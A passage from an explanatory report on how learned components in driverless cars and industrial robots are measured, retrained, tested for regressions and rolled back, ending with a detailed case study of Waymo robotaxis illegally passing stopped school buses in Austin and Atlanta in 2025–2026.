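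The results are less clear for groups with few crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers, based on two crashes. For crashes with cyclists, the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate was 1.19, but with only three crashes the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes, too few to show whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers there.

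Neither study shows whether the vehicles have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo does not compare fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but at the human rate in their data, human drivers would average only 1.1 over 50 million miles and would have a 33 per cent chance of having none.

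### Building a fair human benchmark

The largest difficulty is that companies have to report even a scratch on a driverless car, while people often don't report crashes at all. The US government estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo adds these to its human benchmark for injury crashes. Without this correction, its reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports Waymo's estimate that it avoided 841 injury crashes. That number is more sensitive to the benchmark than the percentage is, and would drop to about 510 without the correction. The comparison of crashes in which an airbag deployed needs no such correction and also gives an 82 per cent reduction, which is reassuring.

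Teoh and colleagues instead removed Waymo's minor incidents. The three researchers read the description of every reported crash and decided whether it was worth reporting, either by agreement between at least two of them or through discussion. They excluded 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents. These judgements are subjective, and many of the descriptions were partly blacked out, but about 139 of the exclusions, or 45 per cent, would have to be wrong for Waymo's rate to match the human one. Across all companies, the police were involved in 16 per cent of the excluded incidents. Adding back 16 per cent of Waymo's exclusions would still leave its rate about 44 per cent below the human one.

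The choice of roads for the benchmark matters as much. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figures imply 76 per cent fewer than a benchmark of 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes explains only part of the fivefold difference between the benchmarks. Much of the rest probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the parts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Waymo's benchmark comes closer to measuring how a person would do on the same trips, but it relies on more modelling.

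Neither benchmark adjusts for the time of day, and both leave out motorways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Of the 64 cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 were empty, so there was nobody inside to injure. This makes injury rates look lower, though it cannot explain the reduction in airbag deployments.

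Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Compared with people driving recent cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Because three kinds of data agree, it is hard to doubt that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the places where the cars have driven.

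That result does not extend to other companies. Teoh and colleagues found 41 comparable driverless crashes for Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, but could not calculate a rate because Cruise had not published suitable mileage data. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Being safer than the average human driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

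### Many versions in one rate

Waymo combines the miles driven on all its software releases. It explains that splitting them would make the results less certain, and that recent miles make up most of the total anyway because the fleet has grown. The combined figure is a fair measure of the fleet's record so far, but it is weak evidence about the version now on the road.

Suppose earlier versions drove 200 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, and a bad update triples the rate over the next 20 million. The combined rate rises only to 0.71, which still looks excellent. When the new version is counted separately, it has 36 injury crashes where the old ones would have had 12, which is an obvious increase. A large fleet can therefore restart its count of injury crashes with each release. This isn't practical for serious injuries because they are too rare. Waymo has about one per 90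 million miles, so 20 million miles would bring 0.2 on average, or 0.7 if the update tripled the risk. In either case, most such updates would produce no serious injuries over that distance.

Yearly figures have the same weakness. Teoh and colleagues' rate for Waymo fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes, so the drop could be due to improvement or chance.

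A low overall crash rate can also hide a recurring dangerous behaviour, as in the school-bus incidents. Suppose a fleet meets a stopped school bus once every 20,000 miles and illegally passes one in ten. Over 20 million miles, it would illegally pass 100 buses. If one in 2,000 of these passes injures a child, the fleet would injure 0.05 children on average, compared with about 13 injury crashes of all kinds at Waymo's rate. The crash statistics would hardly change, even though the cars behave unacceptably at one in ten stopped school buses.

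The behaviour becomes obvious when engineers count failures per encounter instead of crashes per mile. They can also check a correction quickly. If the fleet meets 300 buses in a row without a violation, the failure rate is below 1 per cent by the rule of three, and this fleet would meet that many buses in 6 million miles.

### Do warning signs predict harm?

Illegal passes of school buses are a leading indicator, a measurement that may reveal danger before anyone is hurt. Crash and injury rates are lagging indicators. In UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, a safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the assurance case. If the claim is that the car stops for school buses, the indicator could be the share of buses it passes illegally, with a threshold of 1 in 1,000. Exceeding the threshold shows that the claim is wrong, even if nobody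 has been hurt. Average comfort or punctuality would not qualify, because no safety claim depends on them.

An indicator that directly contradicts a claim is useful whether or not it predicts injuries. It is a different matter to use near-misses to estimate how many injuries will follow, because that assumes a stable ratio between them. Teoh and colleagues' data on minor collisions, from all companies, suggest that the ratio varies a lot:

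| Crash type | Reported incidents | Worth reporting to police | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side impact (T-bone) | 36 | 26 | 72% |
| One vehicle behind another | 262 | 53 | 20% |
| Pedestrian | 39 | 6 | 15% |
| Reversing | 94 | 7 | 7% |

If an update halved the reversing incidents and doubled the side impacts, the total would fall from 736 incidents to 725, but the crashes worth reporting would rise from 159 to about 182. Each type of event therefore needs its own indicator. Even then, an update can change the ratio of near-misses to crashes. For example, a car that follows more closely but brakes sooner may have more near-misses and no more crashes.

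Take-overs by safety drivers were an early indicator of this kind. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted trends to 51 months of Waymo's take-overs, across many software updates. The group's 2020 paper recommends such trends for planning but not for safety claims. Take-overs can become rarer because the car has improved, but also because it has moved to easier roads or its drivers have come to trust it too much.

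It is hard to test whether near-misses predict injuries, because injuries are rare. Suppose a fleet has 2,000 near-misses and 10 injuries in a year, and an update halves the near-misses. If injuries fall in proportion, about 5 would be expected the next year. But there would be a 7 per cent chance of 5 or fewer even if the injury risk had not changed, so that result would be only modest evidence that near-misses predict injuries. Engineers can learn sooner whether near-misses predict minor contacts, which are more common, but this leaves the link from contacts to injuries untested. Published tests of this kind for driverless fleets are hard to find, so near-misses are more useful for deciding where to look for hazards than for estimating how much harm to expect.

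### Deciding what to record

A fleet cannot store everything its sensors detect, and the risk model shows what to keep. For the sorting robot, each element of the model leads to an entry in the log:

| In the risk model | In the log | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Situation: close interaction | Every time a person and the arm share the space | Shows how often harm was possible |
| Event: insufficient distance | Every time the distance falls below the limit | Counts the failures |
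| Domain features | Light level and both speeds | Shows which conditions led to failures |
| Learned component | Version of the vision network | Assigns each result to the right release |

Teams can easily neglect to record uneventful encounters, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without them. Ten violations are much more alarming in 20 encounters than in 20,000.

The log should also distinguish types of failure. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that either accepts a car's planned movement or intervenes, so it can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Records often omit which of these happened. The omission doesn't affect the confidence an assessor can justify if the monitor never fails, but it matters a great deal after a single failure. In one of their examples, an assessor who ignored the two types needed only about a thousandth as many successes to regain confidence as one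 who took them into account. Missing details can therefore make a claim far too optimistic, even when the assessor is trying to be cautious.

Classifying the failures takes work. If the monitor braked and no crash followed, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. To find out which, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. Salako and Muhammad therefore recommend keeping the monitor's inputs from before the intervention, along with the software version and operating conditions. The reconstruction depends on a model of how other people would have reacted, so it can be wrong.

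A log built from the risk model will miss hazards that the model leaves out and any event that the robot's own sensors fail to detect. Engineers can look for these by reviewing footage from an independent camera of a random sample of encounters during ordinary operation. If they find no unrecorded violation in 300 encounters, then by the rule of three such violations probably occur in fewer than 1 per cent of encounters. They need a new sample after each update to the vision network.

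## Update experiments: learning from run-time data

A log makes a robot safer only if somebody acts on it. Suppose the sorting robot's log shows that a worker in dark gloves reached over the belt while the vision network detected no hand. A separate distance sensor detected the violation, and the log entry includes the light level and the network version. The engineers can retrain the network on pictures of such cases, change the conditions in which the robot works, or both.

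### From a logged failure to a new version

A month of operation can produce more failures than people have time to label. If the engineers started with the most common failure, they would spend their time on sorting mistakes. The risk model leads to a different order, as in this invented log:

| Failure | Cases | Possible result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red object read as green, nobody near | 400 | Object in the wrong box | Label a sample later |
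| Dark glove missed near the arm | 12 | Injury | Ban dark gloves today and label these pictures first |
| Hand hidden behind the gripper | 3 | Injury | Slow the arm and add a second camera |

A ban on dark gloves takes effect the same day, but retraining the network may take weeks, so the ban should stay until the new version has passed its tests. Retraining cannot help with the hidden hand, because the hand is not visible in the image. Restricting operation is also better when there are too few examples of a failure for both training and testing.

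*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which BMW used for its Personal Pilot L3 system, applies this thinking to a fleet by including criteria for immediately stopping operation in areas where incidents unexpectedly cluster. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of companies that test self-driving systems, lists a restricted operating domain as one possible outcome of a safety review, alongside release, more testing and redesign.

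The next step is to label the data. A person can label a picture for a hand detector by marking the hand, but the label for a component that chooses movements is what the machine should have done, and there may be several good answers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company automates this step. Software called the Critic flags poor driving in the records, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. After retraining, the company tests the driving software in a simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.

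Waymo explains in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that without a capable Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". However, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Waymo also uses reports from riders and the public, which are a more independent check.

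When the labels are ready, the engineers retrain the network. They can weight the pictures by risk and mix in older ones to protect what the network already does well.

### Retraining a robot arm on its failures

Humeniuk and Reid (2024) carried out most of these steps with MARTENS, a framework described in *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators*. It searches a realistic simulator for situations where a robot arm fails, then uses pictures from those situations to retrain the arm's vision network. The team tested it with Sycodal, a Montreal company, on two industrial cases in which an arm moves three cardboard boxes from a conveyor belt to a pallet. One arm has a suction gripper, and the other has a gripper with two parallel fingers.

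Each network was trained on simulated images and scored a mean average precision of 0.98 out of 1 on similar images. A genetic algorithm then varied the light and the positions and angles of the boxes, favouring situations where the network misjudged a box most. A test failed if the arm could not pick up a box, or if it put the box down more than 5 degrees out of line or more than half the box's size from the target. Each search method ran about 1,100 tests per case, each taking roughly five minutes.

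| | Suction gripper | Parallel gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found by random generation | 532 | 27 |
| Failures found by guided search | 794 | 34 |
| Guided tests rerun after retraining | 839 | 147 |
| Tests that still failed | 1 | 2 |
| Score on real pictures before retraining | 0.911 | 0.723 |
| Score on real pictures after retraining | 0.915 | 0.822 |

With the suction gripper, the arm failed almost half of the random tests despite its network's score of 0.98. Guided search found about 50 per cent more failures than random generation with this gripper, and 26 per cent more with the parallel gripper. The 26 per cent difference is only seven failures and could be due to chance. But guided search also found 112 near-failures with the parallel gripper, compared with 33 for random generation. In a near-failure, the arm completed the task although the network had misjudged a box by more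 than 1 centimetre or 5 degrees.

The team retrained each network on pictures from the failures and near-failures, and more than 99 per cent of these tests then passed. The few remaining failures were caused by problems outside the network. The arm shook before putting down a box, or the parallel gripper did not fit between two boxes. Sycodal's engineers suggested a short pause before placing a box and a faster conveyor belt to spread the boxes out.

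The 99 per cent is weak evidence of a better network, because the tests repeated the situations used for training. A network that had only memorised those pictures could pass too. The rerun also covered only tests that had failed or nearly failed, so it could not reveal new failures in situations the old network had handled well.

The team also ran a more independent test on about 100 real pictures from each workplace. With the suction gripper, retraining on failures hardly changed the score on these pictures, even though it had fixed hundreds of simulated failures. With the parallel gripper, the score rose by about 0.1. The team then trained the networks further on some of the real pictures and tested them on the rest. Networks that had learned from failures scored 0.948 and 0.892, those that had seen only the original simulated pictures scored 0.936 and 0.871, and those without any simulated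 training scored 0.806 and 0.755. Most of the gain came from simulated pictures in general, and about 20 test pictures per case are too few to confirm the small extra gain from the failures. Humeniuk and Reid left tests on the real robot to future work.

Engineers can avoid testing on training data by setting some failures aside before they retrain. They should set aside whole shifts instead of random pictures, because consecutive pictures of the same glove are nearly identical. The reserved failures become a less reliable test if engineers repeatedly use them to choose between versions. If 20 versions each succeed in 90 per cent of situations, the best score on a test of 100 will typically be about 95 per cent by chance. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) shows one way to limit this problem. The developers built a driving system in three stages and used one benchmark only to evaluate frozen versions, never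 to revise the system.

### Why a better average can be a worse system

A network can make fewer errors after an update and still do more harm. In this example, version 1 makes 1,000 errors that each do 1 unit of harm, perhaps a few seconds of lost work. Version 2 corrects 350 of them but makes 150 new errors that each do 10 units of harm.

| | Errors | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
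| Version 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Version 2, remaining old errors | 650 | 1 | 650 |
| Version 2, new errors | 150 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Version 2, all errors | 800 | | 2,150 |

The number of errors falls by 20 per cent, but their total cost more than doubles. Version 2 would be better only if each new error cost less than about 2.3.

Researchers call these new errors negative flips, which *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) defines as cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. An average does not show how many there are. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates with the same average result, where one introduces errors in one case out of ten and the other in three out of ten. New errors cause a further problem when people work beside a robot, because they adapt to the old version.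 A worker who has seen the arm stop for a left hand every day for a year will not expect it to keep moving after an update.

In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured such regressions in two systems that plan a car's path from the positions of surrounding objects. They updated a "deployed" version of each planner on seven groups of recorded driving scenes, one group after another, and compared old and new versions in the same 20-second simulations. A version passed if it caused no collision, stayed on the road, drove in the right direction and made enough progress.

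None of the 24 series of updates in the main experiments ended with a measurable improvement over the deployed version in closed-loop tests. For one planner, PlanTF, 146 results changed from pass to fail over 12 series and only 56 changed from fail to pass, so its pass rate fell from 57 to about 44 per cent. Six of the 12 updated versions looked better than the deployed one on stored data, but all 12 scored worse in closed-loop tests.

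Averages also hid many changes between updates. In groups of scenes that PlanTF had already learned, later updates lost 116 passes and gained 117, so the average barely moved. Some of this was random variation in training. When the researchers repeated the same series of updates with different random numbers, the two final versions had different results on 4 to 13 of the 56 test scenarios. Engineers should therefore retrain more than once before they attribute a few new failures to the new data.

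The main test was too small to detect modest gains reliably, but a larger one with 630 scenarios gave a similar result, with all eight updated versions scoring below the deployed ones. Training on all seven groups together avoided much of the loss but brought no improvement. These findings apply to two planners and a limited set of training methods, and the new data were ordinary driving by experts, not corrected failures. The results show that more data does not automatically make a planner better, but they leave open whether targeted retraining would.

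### Searching for situations where versions differ

A fixed set of tests reveals new errors only in the situations it contains. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoMagic, a tool that searches for other situations in which the old and new versions of a system behave very differently.

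Nobody can specify the correct speed for every scene, so the tool checks how the speed changes when the scene changes. For example, if a pedestrian appears ahead of the car, the car should slow down. The tool runs each version with and without the pedestrian and measures how far the version breaks this rule. Suppose the old version slows from 10 to 7 metres per second and the new one speeds up from 10 to 11. If the violation is the increase in speed, the old version scores 0 and the new one scores 1. The tool searches for scenes and changes that maximise the difference between these scores.

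The group tested CoCoMagic on two versions of the driving system InterFuser in the CARLA simulator. With 200 simulations per search, CoCoMagic found on average 108 per cent more distinct, severe differences than a standard genetic algorithm and 287 per cent more than random search. The counts were small, averaging 2.2 differences per search for CoCoMagic at one middle setting, compared with 1.0 for the genetic algorithm and 0.9 for random search.

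Run-time data can keep the search realistic. The group recorded about 800 scenes while InterFuser drove in the simulator, started some searches from these scenes and penalised tests that differed too much from them. The resulting tests were 59 per cent closer to the recorded driving, but the search found 39 per cent fewer distinct differences, and their average severity halved. Engineers could use recorded scenes to find problems that drivers will probably meet soon, and a less constrained search to find rare but serious ones.

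The score counts improvements as well as regressions, so someone has to find out which version did worse. CoCoMagic helps by summarising the results in at most 30 readable rules. A rule might give a range of positions in which the new version tends to break the expected relation more often. If both versions accelerate equally towards a pedestrian, the difference is zero and the search misses the danger, so the tool can supplement ordinary safety tests but not replace them. The evidence comes from only one driving system in one simulator.

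### When the machine selects its own data

A machine's behaviour affects which data it collects, so errors in one version can carry over to the next. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures with hands show hands in dark gloves. To save space, the machine logs only pictures in which its network detects a hand. If the network detects 98 per cent of the other hands but only 20 per cent of those in dark gloves, the log keeps 931 pictures of other hands and 10 of hands in dark gloves. The share with dark gloves drops from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, so the next network is even less likely to learn to detect them. Keeping a random sample of all pictures avoids this.

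The machine's behaviour also affects which data it collects. A robot that always slows down in dim light records nothing about working at full speed in dim light. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human driving for training, but now has far more data from its driverless cars. The driverless recordings include situations that the software gets into and that a human driver might never have caused, but they contain little about roads and manoeuvres that the software avoids.

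A fallback also hides data, because the log does not record what the learned controller would have done without it. Two versions can therefore have equally clean records even if one depends on the fallback far more often. Human supervisors have a similar effect. Waymo argues that driving without a person in the car reveals situations that human supervision may hide.

### Staged release and rollback

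Even careful tests miss some regressions, so engineers can release an update in stages. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a procedure for robots in which engineers register the new version with its declared changes, check its compatibility and test it in an isolated environment. They then run it in shadow mode and compare its outputs with those of the old version, which stays in control. The new version remains provisional after activation, and if its behaviour drifts too far, the system restores the old one.

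Shadow mode safely finds disagreements but, like a test on stored images, cannot show how the new version's errors build up. The next step is to install the new version on a few machines and let it control them.

Engineers benefit from deciding before an update when they would restore the old version. If the old version needs its fallback on one trip in 1,000, an equally good new version would need it on about 5 trips in 5,000. The engineers might restore the old version if the new one needs its fallback on 11 or more. An equally good version would reach this limit by chance about 1 per cent of the time, while one that needs the fallback three times as often would reach it 88 per cent of the time. Companies can also check their predictions against data from use. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a review before safety-relevant updates and a later analysis of performance data to check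 whether the review was right.

Restoring an old version also brings back its faults. If the factory lifted the ban on dark gloves after the update, it must reinstate the ban when it restores the old network. The engineers must also restore that network's monitors and thresholds, and they should make the change at a safe moment, such as when the arm is still and nobody is beside it.

### Learning while the machine operates

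Online learning removes the pause in which engineers can compare versions. *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that greets hotel guests. When the robot sees an unfamiliar guest, it asks for the guest's name, takes pictures and learns to recognise that person. It has to detect that something is new, decide whether it matters, obtain a label and learn from it, all without an engineer. If the guest gives a false name, the robot learns the wrong name. The system that the group built is a chatbot, which cannot physically hit anyone.

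Aircraft engineers encountered the dangers of such adaptation decades ago. One of the X-15 rocket planes flown by NASA and the US Air Force had a controller that adjusted how strongly it responded to deviations. On 15 November 1967, the plane entered a spin and then a steep dive. The controller began to oscillate, which kept it from reducing its own response. The plane broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams.

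In the 2000s, NASA tested neural networks that adjusted the controls of a modified F-15 in flight while software simulated a jammed tail surface. In results published in 2007, adaptation generally improved the aircraft's pitch response but also made the aircraft prone to rolling oscillations that the pilot's corrections sustained.

Modern networks are also prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task changes weights that the network needs for earlier ones. This happened when CORAL's classifier adapted to poor light. Li and colleagues found an extreme case in their second planner, Diffusion Planner, which started with a closed-loop score of 0.823 out of 1. After a final update on scenes labelled "stationary", one version scored only 0.318, even though the researchers had trained only small added layers, less than 1 per cent of the planner's size. Retraining the whole planner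 did less damage, with a final score of 0.538. Restricting an update to a few weights therefore does not necessarily keep the change in behaviour small.

Replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier groups into each update, almost completely prevented this collapse, and the planner finished at 0.828. But when the "stationary" scenes came first, the planner collapsed even with replay because it had no stored examples yet. A system that learns online should therefore keep examples from its original training. When other groups followed the "stationary" scenes, the next update largely undid the damage. A car learning online would have driven with the bad version until then, whereas engineers releasing updates could have held it back.

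*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) also reports good results with replay. During retraining, the detector's F1 score rose from 0.52 to about 0.65 on new data and from 0.64 to 0.69 on old data. The gain on old data is good evidence that the detector did not broadly lose earlier skills, but it may still make new errors on particular cases that the averages don't show.

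Engineers can also limit the size of each change, but many small changes can add up to a large one. In the two-neuron network, the speed limit was proven to hold for any weight between 0.35 and 0.48, and the weight started at 0.4. If each change can move the weight by up to 0.01, six changes can take it below 0.35. Engineers should therefore also limit the total distance from the version they assessed.

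The software must apply such limits to the final change in the weights. One method Li and colleagues tested removes the part of each correction that would disturb earlier skills. But the training algorithm then rescales the correction, and in one run they traced, about 10 per cent of the change in one set of layers still reached the protected part.

A more cautious design lets a copy of the component learn while the approved version keeps control. The copy takes over only after passing a fixed set of tests, and the system keeps the previous version so it can revert. This slows learning but allows a comparison between versions, which online learning otherwise lacks.

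A machine that learns by trial and error also needs a way to try new actions without causing harm. Safe-exploration methods start from actions known to be safe and allow a new one only if its worst plausible result is still acceptable. Suppose an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second stays 0.35 metres outside the protective distance, and each extra 0.1 metres per second reduces this margin by 0.10 to 0.20 metres. The arm may try 0.6 metres per second, because at least 0.15 metres would remain, but not yet 0.7, which could take it 0.05 metres too close. If the margin at 0.6 turns out to be 0.23 metres, at least 0.03 metres would remain at 0.7, so the arm may try that speed next.

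The guarantee depends on the figure of 0.20 metres. If worn brakes reduce the margin by 0.25 metres at the next step, the arm breaks the limit even though it followed the rule. A large enough figure would prevent this, but it could also keep the arm from ever trying a higher speed that is safe.

Recent driving research focuses on updates between releases. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude learning on the vehicle from their experiments. They also list four studies published since mid-September 2026 that further train driving software in closed-loop simulation or on its own failures.

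## Case reports: field problems and their fixes

Case reports describe what happened when a company changed the software of machines already in service, whereas update experiments compare versions of a system under conditions that researchers choose. The reports include who noticed a fault and whether the machines kept running while engineers worked on it. In one unusually well documented case, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. A school district, two federal agencies and the company all left written records.

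### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a hinged stop sign called a stop arm. Other drivers must stop and wait. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus that was dropping off children. The car came from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and down the other side past the stop arm.

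Media reports of this event led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to open an inquiry on 17 October. The agency noted in its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had been using cameras on its buses to record Waymo cars passing them illegally. On 20 November, the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025) that this had happened 19 times since the school year began, or about 1.5 times a week. In one case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The lawyers also complained that five of the incidents came after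 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place.

Those five incidents are weak evidence against the fix. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, so some of the cars may not have had it yet. An incident on 1 December is stronger evidence, because the whole fleet had the new software by then. The bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute when the car passed, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

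On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A software recall is a formal notice to the regulator and need not involve a visit to a garage. These cars had received the remedy more than three weeks earlier. But School Transportation News reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the incidents continued, and that the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026. On 23 January, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation (Education Week, 2026).

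On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the remedy. The agency has not concluded that the remedy was inadequate, and intends to use the query to determine whether it was and what caused the later incidents.

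Waymo's account is more favourable. In December 2025, the company said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). In November 2026, it said it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Waymo stated in its recall report that the behaviour had caused no collisions and that the systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working while the cars passed the buses.

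### Why the cars moved on too early

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the only detailed explanation of the fault. Waymo supplied the report's contents, so the explanation is the company's, not a finding by the regulator.

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. This is sensible in ordinary traffic, where a car that is holding up a bus should get out of its way. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. A software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, then changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that change, the fault could develop as follows:

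bus stops with its signals on → car slows or stops → software calculates that the car may be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle → car moves on to clear the way → car passes the bus while its signals are still on

The new predictions activated the priority-vehicle feature at the wrong time, which made the car move. Engineers who tested only the updated predictions could have found them better on average and still missed their effect on this older feature. The remedy gives staying still for a bus with active signals priority over clearing the way. Waymo's description of the remedy does not mention correcting the predictions, so the software may still sometimes misjudge whether the car is blocking a bus, but this should no longer make the car move.

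The federal documents do not attribute the fault to a learned component. The cause field in the recall report is blank, and the description of a changed prediction "method" could describe either a retrained neural network or rewritten ordinary code. A learned predictor is plausible because Waymo uses learned models widely. Either way, the case is relevant to learned components because an update to one part of the system changed the timing of another part's actions.

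The fault may not explain all of the incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November, but the Austin district alone had counted 19 incidents by 20 November. At least seven of those incidents therefore have no citation that Waymo linked to the fault. The district's videos go back to the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but Waymo dates the first known event from this fault to 22 September. If both dates are right, the earliest incidents may well have had another cause.

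### Several ways to break one rule

The clearest evidence of another cause comes from an incident on 12 January 2026, described in the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin met an oncoming bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who helps the cars with unclear situations, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it illegally during the same stop.

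The software had correctly stopped the car, but a safeguard meant to resolve the software's uncertainty made it move. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it may find further contributing factors, such as what the assistant could see on the screen.

Waymo gave yet another explanation for the Atlanta event. The car had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to the company's statement in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. Austin's director of school transport said that some cars did not stop at all. The last column of this table is an inference from Waymo's description of the remedy:

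| Why the car passed the bus | Who gave the explanation | Likely effect of the November fix |
|---|---|---|
| It was clearing the way for a priority vehicle | Waymo, in the recall report | Should prevent it |
| The signals were not visible from its angle | Waymo, about Atlanta | Little, unless the car recognises the bus another way |
| A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | NTSB, about 12 January | Little, since the answer was that no signals were active |
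| It never stopped, for unknown reasons | Austin school district | Unknown |

A hazard analysis would start from the event in all four rows, a car passing a school bus while the bus's signals are active. The property to check is that this never happens. A narrower property, such as "the car does not move on to clear the way for a bus", is easier to test, but a car whose software always satisfied it could still pass buses for the other reasons.

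It is unclear whether Waymo checked the broad property or the narrow one, because the recall report mentions "successful validation" without giving the tests or the pass mark. The update included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so the company was working on more than one cause. But tests of the driving software alone could not have revealed the problem of 12 January, because they would not include the remote assistant. An STPA diagram would show the assistant as a controller, and an analyst would ask when it is dangerous for the assistant to answer "No". One possible safeguard is to require a second person to confirm that answer whenever the car has stopped for what may be a school bus.

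### Who noticed, and what counted as proof

Waymo's fleet monitoring detected an early sign of the problem on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then moved on before the stop arm had retracted. The Atlanta event happened the same day, but the two may be separate, because the recall report gives no city and describes a car that slowed rather than stopped. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the fault. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a fix without waiting for the next scheduled update.

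The district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and they provided an independent count that would include any violations the cars failed to log. The cameras may be one reason Austin features so prominently in this case, since a city without them could have as many incidents but very few records.

Proving that the fix worked was harder than reporting the fault. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. The director of school transport said two or three more violations followed. A test like this is useful for recording what different buses' lights look like. However, it may not reproduce the traffic in which the software wrongly calculates that the car is in the way, and it is too short to reveal a rare failure reliably. If a car illegally passes one bus in 200, a test with 100 encounters has a 61 per cent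 chance of showing no violation.

The on-road rate of illegal passes per stopped bus, before and after the update, would be more convincing. The public documents include no rate above which Waymo would reopen the investigation or restrict the cars.

### Whether to keep driving near schools

The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In a 24 November email published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. The district told Reuters in early December that Waymo had refused to halt operations around schools. The company did not explain why, according to the article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

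There is a reasonable argument for continuing. The request covers more than eight hours a day, and some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. If Waymo's cars illegally pass buses less often per encounter than human drivers do, taking them off the road could increase the total.

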